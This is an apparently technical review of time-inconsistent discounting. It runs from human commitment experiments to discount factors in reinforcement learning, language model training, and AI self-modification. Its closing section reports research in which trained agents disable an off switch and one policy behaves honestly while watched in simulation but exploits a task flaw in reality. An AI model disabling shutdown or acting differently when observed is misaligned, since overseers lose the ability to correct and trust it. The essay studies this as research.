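The models of delegation show which successor an agent would choose if it wanted one. Experiments on people can test whether agents with reversing preferences want to be bound at all. They offer people a commitment and record who accepts it and how much they will pay. Many people accept a free commitment, but far fewer will pay for one. Some of those who accept don't seem to be trying to control themselves.

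### Rickshaw drivers and gym members

In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants allocate real work over time, and ran a companion study with money. They found very little time-inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about work, which people cannot borrow or lend. Participants who showed more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment. When the commitment was free, 59% accepted it, but few would pay for it.

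Some cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, gave up income for an incentive to stay sober. For *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) recruited 229 men who reported averaging three to nine standard drinks a day. They visited an office daily for three weeks and took a breathalyser test. Once a week, some of them chose between a fixed payment per visit and a payment that was higher if they arrived sober. More than half chose the sobriety payments when these could never exceed the fixed ones. More than a third still chose them when the fixed payment was higher than the payment for arriving sober. These men gave up about 10% of their daily income even if they came sober every day.

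Schilbach chose men for whom drinking was likely to be a serious problem, so a third is not an estimate for people in general. But the men chose in three separate weeks, so they are less likely to have misunderstood the choice. The payments raised the share of men arriving sober by 13 percentage points, though they mostly drank later in the day rather than less.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, doubted that everyone who accepts a commitment wants to be bound. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Someone who doesn't want to influence his later self can only lose by choosing the conditional payment, yet 64%, 49% and 32% chose it at the three targets. When the researchers instead made the conditional $80 depend on going fewer times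 than the target, between 27% and 34% chose it. Nearly half of those who committed to going more often also committed, at the same target, to going less often.

A person trying to control himself would not want both contracts. Carrera and colleagues think that many members misjudged an unfamiliar offer or liked to say yes. Even a low rate of error can greatly inflate apparent demand. If 5% of people want a contract and 10% of choices are mistakes, about 14% will choose it. They surveyed 33 studies of commitment contracts and found that only 17 mentioned explanations of this kind. Take-up was lower in studies where people had to stake their own money.

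Carrera and colleagues did find some wish to be bound when they used a more careful measure. They asked members what they would pay for a higher reward per visit, and compared this with what the reward would be worth to someone who did not want to change his behaviour. The difference implied that members valued each extra visit by their later selves at $1.78. Some members also learned how often they had gone in the past and that people at the gym tended to overestimate their visits. This information raised what they would pay to change their behaviour but lowered their demand for the contracts, presumably because they saw that they might miss the target and lose the $80. So an agent that becomes more aware of its inconsistency may become less willing to accept a particular commitment.

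People also choose commitments that do not work. In a field experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55% defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because they chose penalties that were too small, as a partially naive agent would. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) found that students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not raise the share of tasks they completed.

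### Why a deadline is seldom worth its price

If present bias is common, it is puzzling that people buy so little commitment. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) points out that very few commitment products have reached the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students. He counts only pure restrictions on choice, not houses or pensions. His explanation is that commitments take away flexibility, people underestimate their own bias, and contracts take money or trouble to set up.

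In his main example, a person with β = 0.7 has to do a task that takes an hour. Giving up that hour is as bad as losing $20 on average, but on any given day the figure may be anywhere from $0 to $40, depending on what else the person could be doing. Each day of delay loses the person another $5. Every day, the person learns that day's figure and decides whether to do the task.

Solving Laibson's equations for these numbers shows how little a deadline has to offer:

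| How the person decides when to act | Expected total loss |
|---|---|
| No present bias: acts on the first day when the effort is below $20 | $15.00 |
| β = 0.7: acts on the first day when the effort is below about $14.70 | $15.97 |
| Binding deadline on the first day | $20.00 |

Procrastination adds 97 cents to the expected loss, while the deadline adds $5 because the person has to do the task even on a busy day. A deadline would help if each day of delay cost more than about $11. But with effort varying this much, a deadline would never save more than about $2, and Laibson puts the price of arranging a contract at $5.

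A partly naive person sees even less reason to commit. If he expects his later selves to have β = 0.85, he thinks procrastination will add only about 23 cents. Laibson concludes that even agents who know they are present-biased choose commitment only in special cases. Carrera and colleagues extend his argument to many other patterns of uncertainty. In one of their examples, nobody who expects a β of 0.8 or more wants any commitment to go to the gym if there is at least a one-in-five chance that going won't be worthwhile.

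### Reversals caused by poor forecasts

Laibson's procrastinator has a self-control problem too small to be worth fixing, but other agents can reverse their choices without having one. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes a perfectly patient agent that estimates the value of future rewards by imagining them. Its estimates are right on average but noisy, and the noise increases with the delay. The agent allows for this by moving each estimate towards the usual value of such rewards, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest.

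If μ is the usual value and s is the raw estimate of a reward t days away, the agent's best guess is

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

This formula holds if the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. The number α is the variance that each day of delay adds, divided by the variance of the rewards.

Let α = 1 and μ = 0, and suppose the rewards are really worth 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the agent's guesses of these values average 8 and 10, so it tends to favour waiting. On Tuesday, it sees the 16 clearly, but its guesses about the 30 average only 15, so it tends to take the 16. Sliding hyperbolic weights produce the same numbers.

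Yet the agent would pay nothing on Monday to bind itself. On Tuesday it will want the same things as on Monday and will know more about them. It also doesn't expect to change its mind, because its best prediction of Tuesday's guess is its current guess. An outsider who knows the true values can foresee the reversal and see that a commitment would get the agent the 30. But on Monday the agent can't distinguish this case from one in which Wednesday's reward only looks large, so it would pay for better forecasts rather than for a commitment.

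Gabaix and Laibson cite several findings that fit their model. Monkeys discount by about 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but very little when the same choice is presented as foraging. People choose more patiently if they have an hour to think beforehand, and the students in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment procrastinated less as they gained experience with the task. The model does not explain why rickshaw drivers paid to stay sober, but Gabaix and Laibson say that poor forecasting exists alongside present bias.

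### An unknown risk of losing the reward

In 1998, Peter Sozou mathematically modeled a patient agent that doesn't know how likely a promised reward is to be lost. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that this account leaves no role for a dislike of waiting itself. If the agent knew the risk, and the risk was constant, it would discount exponentially. Because it doesn't know the risk, it has to average over the possibilities. Dangerous promises mostly fail early, so those that survive a long delay are mostly safe, and the average chance of survival falls steeply at first and slowly later.

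*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the general formula, which yields the curve 1/(1+t) in a simple case. Suppose the agent doesn't know the rate of loss per day, λ, and gives each possible rate the probability density e^(−λ), so that its expected rate is 1. The chance that a reward survives for t days is then the average of e^(−λt) over these rates, which is 1/(1+t).

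On Monday, this agent thinks that Tuesday's 16 has a 1/2 chance of surviving and Wednesday's 30 has a 1/3 chance. It values them at 8 and 10, as the hyperbolic agent does, and plans to wait. If the offer is still open on Tuesday, the agent learns that the risk is probably lower than it thought. The chance that the 30 lasts one more day is now its chance of surviving two days divided by its chance of surviving one, or (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The agent therefore values the 30 at 20, which is more than 16, so it still waits.

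A hyperbolic agent that froze its discount curve on Monday would also value the 30 at 20 on Tuesday. The updating agent reaches the same weights by learning, without changing its preferences.

An experimenter could easily mistake this agent for an inconsistent one. Suppose on Tuesday he makes a new promise, unconnected with the first, of 16 now or 30 the next day. The agent has learned nothing about the risk to this promise, so it values the 30 at 15 and takes the 16. Anyone who compared this choice with Monday's plan would record a reversal, though the agent never abandoned a plan. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that "hyperbolic discounting" can mean either that an agent is more patient when both rewards are further away, or that it changes its mind about a single pair of rewards as they approach. Sozou's model explains the first pattern but not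 the second, because its agent becomes more determined to wait as the rewards approach.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, an agent can be right to change its mind. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a bush of more nourishing blackberries that usually ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, and crows might eat either one before the bird does. The bird starts with the blackberries, partly because they may ripen early. As days pass without early ripening, that chance shrinks, and the blackberries lose more value than the raspberries because they offer more food. Eventually the bird does better by moving to the raspberries, so a commitment to the blackberries would only hurt it. But an animal that evolved to switch at the right moment in typical conditions may switch too soon in unusual ones. Dasgupta and Maskin note that pigeons in experiments have learned to commit themselves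 when this happens.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The agents in the table all value the two rewards at 8 and 10 on Monday, on average in the case of noisy forecasts.

| Source of the curve 1/(1+t) | Tuesday's values (16 / 30) | Tuesday's choice | Choice if values and delivery are certain | Most it would pay on Monday to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding weights, sophisticated | 16 / 15 | takes 16 | takes 16 | 2 |
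| Sliding weights, naive | 16 / 15 | takes 16 | takes 16 | nothing |
| Noisy forecasts | 16 / 15 on average | usually takes 16 | waits | nothing |
| Unknown risk of loss | 16 / 20 | waits | waits | nothing |

A discount curve fitted to Monday's choices therefore cannot show whether an agent would pay to change itself, and this includes the curves that researchers have fitted to language models. In the most informative test, the experimenter would tell the agent exactly what both rewards are worth, guarantee their delivery, and have it choose between them on Monday and again on Tuesday. If the agent still reversed its choice, poor forecasts and unknown risks could not be the reason. The experimenter could then offer on Monday, for a price between 0 and 2, to remove Tuesday's option of taking the 16. Only the sophisticated agent would accept. To check for mistakes like those of the gym members,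 the experimenter should also offer to remove the option of waiting, which none of these agents would pay for.

Reddinger (2025) tested part of this on people. Workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and again when the work was imminent. Their present bias was far greater when the consequence of their choice was certain. Neither of the two models without a self-control problem explains this, because in both the agent compares expected values, and giving a choice only some chance of taking effect scales down both options equally. The result suggests that part of human present bias is a real pull towards what is immediate and certain.

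### From people to systems that can edit themselves

A deadline appeals little to Laibson's procrastinator because it makes him act on a particular day. A rewrite could remove his present bias and leave him free to choose the day. His expected loss would then fall from $15.97 to $15, whereas the deadline would raise it to $20. People's reluctance to buy deadlines is therefore weak evidence that an AI would leave its discounting alone. But the rewrite would save him only 97 cents, so the fourth premise of the argument for self-modification would fail if the edit took more effort than that was worth or carried a modest risk of damage.

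Naivety could carry over to an AI more directly. Without any reward for going, the gym members expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. In the first wave of the experiment, Carrera and colleagues showed people only their past attendance, which did not change their forecasts. Also telling people that members tended to be overoptimistic helped, but they still recognised only about half of their present bias. An AI might likewise have a complete log of its past choices and fail to use it when predicting its next one.

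None of these experiments offered people a permanent change to their discounting, but the sobriety payments came close to offering a temporary one. The payments raised the drivers' savings by more than 50% compared with men who received similar payments regardless of drinking. A savings account that the men could not touch until the end of the study also raised savings, but it added nothing for those who already had the sobriety payments. Schilbach takes this as evidence that alcohol makes people more present-biased. If so, a driver who pays to stay sober changes what his later self will want and no longer needs to lock up his money. But he may want to be sober for other reasons, so his choice does not show that he would pay to become more patient.

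## Discounting in deep reinforcement learning: algorithms and experiments

Researchers have to infer a rickshaw driver's discounting from his choices, but in reinforcement learning an engineer usually sets the agent's discounting with a single number in the program, the discount factor γ. This makes it easier to see where the agent's consistency comes from. Most of the work below is in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network stores what the agent has learned.

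### What γ does in training

Many algorithms estimate the value of each available action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that will follow it. After every step, the program moves its estimate towards

r + γV,

where r is the reward it has just received and V is its current estimate of everything that comes afterwards. Over many repetitions, information about a distant reward passes back through the steps that led to it.

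This shortcut depends on exponential weights. Measured from the next step, the coming rewards have weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on. Measured from the present step, the same rewards have weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, so multiplying the next step's value by γ gives its present value. No single multiplier does this for hyperbolic weights. In the example of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, Tuesday's agent values the 30 at 15. Multiplying that by 1/2, the weight on one day's delay, gives 7.5, but Monday's agent values the 30 at 10. A program that used 1/2 in the standard update would value Monday's options at 8 and 7.5, plan to take the 16, and take it, because it would now be an exponential agent with δ = 0.5. The standard update works toward consistent preferences for any constant γ the engineer picks, without the agent doing anything to bring this about.

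The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1−γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies 100 or more steps away, but less than 1% lies 500 or more steps away.

Engineers choose γ mainly for its effect on learning. A factor below 1 keeps the total discounted reward finite when a task never ends. It also reduces the noise from distant rewards, which depend on many things besides the action the program is evaluating. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) explains that when γ is close to 1, the variance of the updates grows sharply and training can become slow and unstable.

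Designers often want an agent to maximize its total undiscounted reward. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019), Nota and Thomas write that the discounted objective corresponds to few real tasks. In one example, an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait two steps for a reward of 2. With γ = 1/2, the later reward is worth only 0.5, so the agent learns to take the immediate one, which gives a lower total reward. This agent is short-sighted but not time-inconsistent.

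### Language models usually train without discounting

In reinforcement learning on language models, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is usually one complete answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also calls this common practice. The model often gets a single reward at the end, such as for a correct solution. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a 500-token answer would be discounted to only 0.7% of its value at the first token, which would strongly favour short answers. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason for using γ = 1. Every answer ends, so the total reward stays finite without discounting.

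One exception is *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), which compared training Gemma 2 with γ = 0.98 and with γ = 1. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 88.1% with discounting and 87.1% without, and the difference on a second test was smaller.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten a model's reasoning. They reduced the reward for a correct answer as the number of reasoning tokens grew, which works like a small penalty per token. They proved that, in any finite set of policies, if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the policy that maximizes discounted reward is the one with the shortest successful answers among the most accurate policies.

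How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it answers in 100 tokens and 90% of the time when it uses 1,100. Discounting favours the longer answer only if γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is above 8/9, so γ must be above about 0.9999. In the experiments, discounting substantially shortened answers on several sets of mathematics problems without changing accuracy. To make the comparison fair, Ayoub and colleagues let the discounted models generate more answers during training, so that each method processed a similar number of tokens.

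Setting γ to 1 is exponential discounting with a factor of 1, so it is consistent within an answer. But γ applies to tokens rather than days, so it determines how training credits the model's words, not how the model ranks the dates they describe. A model trained with γ = 1 could still recommend waiting for the 30 when asked on Monday and taking the 16 when asked on Tuesday.

### A mismatched objective is not an inconsistent agent

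Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of a policy network to make actions with good results more likely. If the objective is the total reward discounted from the start of the episode, the adjustment for the action at step t should include a factor of γᵗ, because the rewards that follow from that action arrive at least t steps after the start. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.007 at step 500, so the agent would learn very little about how to behave late in a long episode. Most code therefore leaves the factor out, though it still discounts rewards by how long after each action they arrive.

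Nota and Thomas checked eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the factor, but only one of the eight papers introducing them mentioned this. Nota and Thomas then proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective, although it may still improve one.

In their two-step counterexample, the agent chooses the right action with probability p at the first step and q at the second, and it earns 1 if it gets both right. The discounted objective is γpq, which has slope γq in p and γp in q. Without the factor γᵗ, the update uses γq and p instead. For any smooth function, the slope in p must change with q at the same rate as the slope in q changes with p. Here those rates are γ and 1, so no function has these slopes unless γ = 1.

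The result can be very bad if the agent has to behave the same way in different situations. In another of their examples, γ is 0 and a single parameter sets the probability of choosing A rather than B at every step. Always choosing A earns 1, then −2, then 100, while always choosing B earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts towards the objective, so A is better, and it also earns far more in total. But the update gives the first two steps equal weight and uses only the immediate reward at each. The first step favours A by 2 and the second favours B by 4, so the agent learns to choose B, which is the worst policy for both the objective and the total reward.

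Nota and Thomas used γ = 0 for simplicity, but similar examples exist for values such as 0.99 in long tasks. In an October 2026 revision, they limited the theorem to the basic form of the update, so it does not automatically apply to algorithms that reuse old data or add other terms. They also acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice.

Dropping γᵗ does not make an agent time-inconsistent. With a constant γ above 0, the agent ranks the remaining plans the same way at every step, so it never comes to prefer a plan it rejected earlier. Dropping the factor does change how much each step influences training, which affects the final policy when steps have to share parameters.

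*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) offers two ways to understand the practice. The algorithms it studies have a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which chooses actions. If the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total reward, γᵗ equals 1 and it is correct to leave it out of the actor's update, while discounting in the critic only makes the values easier to learn. If the aim is to maximize the discounted total, the extra weight on late steps is an additional training task that may help the network.

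Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, follows the first interpretation. He shows that the update differs from the true slope of the undiscounted total by an amount at most proportional to 1−γ. If γ rises towards 1 fast enough while the learning steps shrink, the method regains the usual guarantees for following the undiscounted objective.

Such a schedule changes the agent's preferences during training. With γ = 0.9, an early version prefers a reward of 16 now to 17 at the next step, which it values at 15.3. With γ = 0.99, a later version values the 17 at 16.83 and waits. Neither version breaks its own plan if γ changes only between episodes. But an agent that plans under one discount factor and acts under another can reverse its preferences, as Gan and colleagues' agent does when its factor falls from 0.95 to 0.75.

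Planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead and replan at every step are often inconsistent in the full sense. They give no weight to a date beyond the horizon until it comes within range, which is why the constant-horizon agent in the corridor waits forever. Adding an accurate estimate of the value beyond the horizon would solve the problem.

| Practice | What changes | Can a later self want to break the plan? |
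|---|---|---|
| Train with γ = 0.99, judge by undiscounted score | the objective, between training and evaluation | no |
| Drop γᵗ from the update | the influence of each step on training | no |
| Raise γ between episodes | the preferences of successive versions | only if a plan spans the change |
| Look a fixed number of steps ahead | the weight on dates as they come into view | yes |
| Apply hyperbolic weights afresh at each step | the relative weight of two dates | yes |

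### Agents with hyperbolic values

The last practice in the table needs a special algorithm, since the standard update cannot handle hyperbolic weights. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built one from learners that discount exponentially. If the discount factor γ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average of γ is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and the average of γᵗ is 1/(1+t), which is a hyperbolic weight. A program can therefore use the standard update to learn values for many discount factors at once, then average them to get the hyperbolic value. In practice, the program uses a small set of factors and takes a weighted sum of their values.

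Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths, and path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. There was no danger during training, but in the test the agent faced a risk of dying at each step that was constant within an episode but varied unpredictably between episodes. As Sozou's model predicts, hyperbolic values were more accurate under these conditions, with an average squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. When the risks came from a different distribution with the same average, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.235 compared with 0.266). The agent makes only one choice in Pathworld, so the test could not detect a preference reversal.

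They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games, and the hyperbolic version did better than the original on 14 of 19 games. To find out why, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned values for all the discount factors but used only one factor's values to choose actions, so its choices followed ordinary exponential discounting. It did nearly as well. The improvement seems to have come from learning about several horizons at once, which probably gave the network a better representation of the game, and not from acting on hyperbolic preferences.

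This agent applies the curve afresh in every situation, so it would take the 16 on Tuesday whatever it had preferred on Monday. Schultheis and colleagues objected in 2022 that such a policy cannot represent preferences that change during a task, because it ignores how much time has passed. They derived a continuous-time equation for the best policy under any discount function and trained a neural network to solve it. Unless discounting is exponential, the value of a situation and the best action generally both depend on the time since the start.

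They tried the method on two simulated problems, using hyperbolic discount curves steep enough to keep the total value finite. In the first, the agent can spend its income for immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spends at first and later invests. In the second, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away in the opposite direction. It goes to the small reward, stays there for a while, then sets off for the large one. With exponential discounting, the preferred action in a given situation does not change over time in either problem.

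Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but they are not reversals in Strotz's sense. The discounting comes from an unknown risk that the task will end, as in Sozou's model, so the initial plan already includes the later switch.

### A policy that keeps to its first preferences

Moghimi and colleagues combined the two approaches. Like Fedus and colleagues, they learn values for several exponential factors, but they change the weights on those factors during the episode. At step t, the agent multiplies the initial weight on each factor γ by γᵗ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If it starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.9, then after five steps the weight on 0.5 has fallen to about 5% and the weight on 0.9 has risen to about 95%, so the agent becomes more patient over time.

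In the running example, the same adjustment produces the frozen discount curve that Monday's agent would have chosen for its successor, so the agent waits for the 30. The policy follows date-anchored preferences, anchored at the start of the episode. Moghimi and colleagues describe it as the best plan, assuming pre-commitment. Restarting the clock with every new game causes no conflict, because the agent in one game gives no weight to rewards in another.

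Moghimi and colleagues compared this time-dependent policy with Fedus and colleagues' method on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. Both agents used ten discount factors and approximated the curve 1/(1+0.05t). Training lasted 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and they left out some especially difficult games. The time-dependent policy scored higher in 39 of the 50 games, with an average improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%.

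The time-dependent agent could also see how many steps had passed, an advantage unrelated to its preferences. Moghimi and colleagues therefore trained a version of the older method that received the same information but still restarted its discount curve at every step. They also trained two agents that acted on a single exponential discount factor.

| The time-dependent policy compared with | Could the other agent see the time? | Games in which the time-dependent policy did better | Median improvement |
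|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic weights applied afresh | no | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the time added | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors learned, acting on the largest | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One factor, γ = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

When the older method was also given the time, the average advantage fell to 15.73%, so part of the original difference probably came from having the time as an input. Moghimi and colleagues attribute the rest to consistency, but greater patience could also explain it. An agent that applies the curve 1/(1+0.05t) afresh at every step always has a one-step discount factor of about 0.95. If the agent instead measures t from the start, the factor is already about 0.99 at step 100, and in the approximation it keeps rising to just below 0.999.

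The scores are undiscounted sums of the rewards in a game, with the size of each reward limited as is common in training, so a more patient agent could score higher even if consistency itself made no difference. The agent that always acted on the largest discount factor was patient throughout and still did worse in 36 games, which counts against this explanation. But that agent could not see the time, so a patient exponential agent with a clock would be a better test.

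A separate experiment shows that following the initial preferences does not always produce a higher total. An agent invested money over 30 periods and could pay for one goal halfway through and another, worth twice as much, at the end. With hyperbolic discounting measured from the start, it achieved the early goal in 44% of simulations and the late one in 59%. An agent that did not discount achieved them in 23% and 74%, and its average total was 1,702, compared with 1,612 for the hyperbolic agent. The hyperbolic agent was impatient for the early goal from the start, and it acted on that preference.

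### What an agent would have to choose for itself

None of these agents could change its own discounting. Moghimi and colleagues wrote the formula that adjusts the weights, supplied the clock and trained each agent separately. Their experiments compare a sliding agent with the kind of successor it might choose, but do not test whether it would.

They do provide some evidence about how hard the change would be. If discounting is an explicit formula in the code, anchoring it requires only a clock and a new set of weights at each step. Learning with ten discount factors took less than 5% more computing time than learning with one. But an agent already trained with sliding weights might have to relearn its values, because they depend on how it will act later.

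The most a sliding agent would give up to anchor its weights is the difference between the two policies' values, calculated with the weights it has at the first step. Moghimi and colleagues report undiscounted game scores, so the improvement in those scores doesn't measure this difference. An experiment on self-modification would need to measure it, offer the agent an early action that anchors its weights, and vary how much reward the action takes away. It would also need a control agent with exponential weights, for which the action should be worthless.

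The outcome of such an experiment could depend on which action the learning algorithm uses in its updates. A calculation with the running example shows this, though it follows from the update rules and is not a published result. Suppose an agent learns a value for every γ between 0 and 1, averages them, and can bind itself on Monday to wait for the 30. Binding itself is worth 10. If the update for every γ uses the action the agent will actually take on Tuesday, not binding itself is worth 8, because the agent has learned from experience that it takes the 16. It would therefore give up as much as 2 to be bound. Moghimi and colleagues' algorithm uses one shared action in this way.

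If the update for each γ instead assumes whichever action is best for that γ, the values for low γ are calculated as if the agent will get the 16, and those for high γ as if it will get the 30. The agent then values doing nothing at about 10.8, which is more than it can get from either course of action, so it would refuse the commitment even if committing didn't reduce its reward. Two agents with the same hyperbolic curve could therefore make opposite choices about binding themselves because of a one-line difference in their update code.

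## Whether coherence comes from training or from the agent's own choice

An agent that plans on Monday to wait for Wednesday's 30 may keep to that plan on Tuesday for any of three reasons. Its designer may have given it a consistent objective, training may have favoured policies that do well over a whole episode, or the agent may have foreseen that its later self would take the 16 and acted to prevent it. Miller and Yampolskiy predicted the third, but the agent waits on Tuesday in all three cases, so that choice alone can't show which reason applies.

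| Source of the consistency | What has to be true | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's objective | An engineer chose consistent weights, such as a constant γ. The agent needs no picture of its own future behaviour. | No reversals once the agent has learned the task, and no interest in commitment |
| Selection in training | Training scores whole episodes from a fixed start, the policy can tell the time, and it sometimes tries the right action. | Reversals that fade as training goes on, mainly in situations like those in training |
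| The agent's own act | The agent foresees the reversal, judges it by its present preferences, can prevent it, and gains more than it gives up. | A payment or an edit on a particular date, and reversals that persist if the agent has no means of preventing them |

Foresight can also make an agent's behaviour steady while its preferences still conflict. If a sophisticated agent has no way to commit itself, it plans on Monday to take the 16 and then takes it, so it never breaks a plan. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) recommends such plans for a learning agent that acts on a person's behalf, because the agent won't abandon them when it reconsiders later. An observer who looked only for broken plans would call this agent consistent, but offering it a commitment on Monday would reveal the conflict.

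### What scoring whole episodes does to a policy

Training can remove reversals without any act of self-modification. The argument below is a derivation from the definitions, not a published finding.

Suppose training scores each episode by its total discounted reward, measuring every delay from the start of the episode, and keeps the changes to the policy that raise the score. Every episode starts on Monday, and a reward t days later has weight 1/(1+t). A policy that waits on Tuesday scores 10 and one that takes the 16 scores 8, so training favours waiting. If delays were measured from Tuesday, taking the 16 would score higher, 16 against 15, but training never makes that comparison because no episode starts on Tuesday.

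The same is true of any other discount function. The score always uses the weights of the first step, so the highest-scoring policy is the one the first self would choose for all its successors. The agent doesn't have to foresee a reversal, care about its later preferences or have access to its own code.

The policy does usually have to know the time. In the earlier example, the agent chooses twice between 7 now and 10 a day later. Under Monday's weights, the best plan is to take the 7 the first time and wait for the 10 the second time. A policy that cannot tell the two choices apart has to treat them alike, so it scores 1/6 less. Moghimi and colleagues prove a general version for episodes of known length. For any discount function that never rises, they work backwards from the last step to find an optimal policy with a separate rule for each step. For endless tasks, they follow such a policy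 up to some horizon, then switch to a fixed policy based on exponential discounting, and they bound the resulting loss.

The start dates of the episodes matter as much as the discount function. Suppose a share s of episodes start on Tuesday and the rest on Monday, and the policy can see the date but not when its episode began. Waiting on Tuesday raises the score by 2 in episodes that started on Monday and lowers it by 1 in those that started on Tuesday. The average effect is 2(1−s) − s, or 2 − 3s, so training favours waiting only if s is below two thirds. If every episode started on Tuesday, training would teach the policy to take the 16 instead of waiting.

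A method that re-plans at every step with sliding weights, as Fedus and colleagues' Atari agent did, acts as if each step began a new episode, so it takes the reward of 16. More training will improve its estimates of the two rewards but will not change its choice, because the rule for choosing stays the same.

A language model's training episode is usually a single answer, so this pressure would not directly affect a choice the model makes later in a new conversation.

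Training also can't favour a better behaviour until the model tries it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied how readily language models abandon a familiar action after it fails. Reinforcement learning on outcomes moved the models towards the best policy, so they switched more where switching helped and less where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the text the models first learned from, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. By the same logic, a policy that always takes the 16 never produces the episode that scores 10, so its reversal could persist through any amount of training.

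### Which learners allow for their own later actions

An agent will give up reward to bind itself only if its value estimates reflect what it will actually do later, which depends on how its learning algorithm updates them. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, for example because a supervisor steps in or the agent has damaged itself.

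They compared four algorithms. Q-learning updates the value of an action as if the agent will take the best available action next. Virtual Sarsa instead uses whatever action the policy would choose next, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that receive the most reward, without evaluating individual steps.

When nobody interferes with the agent's actions, Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and methods that maximise total reward all aim at the same policy. With interference, Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody interfered, provided they try every action often enough. Empirical Sarsa, if it settles on a policy, allows for interference with its future actions but not with its present one. A method that maximises total reward allows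 for interference with both.

In one test, the agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the task earned 1 more in either place. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent received −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Two other tests used small grids. In one, a supervisor might halt the agent unless it took a detour to disable an off switch. In the other, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random.

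| Algorithm | Oversight test | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | goes to reality, tries to exploit, gets −3 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | the same | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | stays in the simulation and exploits, gets 1 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | behaves honestly in the simulation, exploits in reality, gets 3 | yes | no |

A later self with different preferences interferes with the present plan much as the supervisor does. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.6 wants to wait for the 30, but something makes it take the 16 every Tuesday. On Monday, waiting is worth 10.8 to it and the 16 is worth 9.6. An agent trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies would learn to give up as much as 1.2 to stop the interference, while one trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa would give up nothing, however often it happened. Applying these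 results to later selves is an inference, since the agents in the study all discounted exponentially and the interference came from outside.

The last two columns of the table show that every algorithm that avoided the whisky also disabled the off switch. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which interventions the algorithm treats as changes to its actions and which it treats as ordinary events in the world. Otherwise, an agent that protects its plans from its later self may well protect them from its supervisors too, as in the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

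Evolution strategies also show that a learner's behaviour reveals little about its reasoning. The algorithm varied some parameters and kept the versions with the highest totals, yet the resulting policy deceived the supervisor as if it had thought about being watched. A policy that avoided its own later temptations could arise in the same way.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

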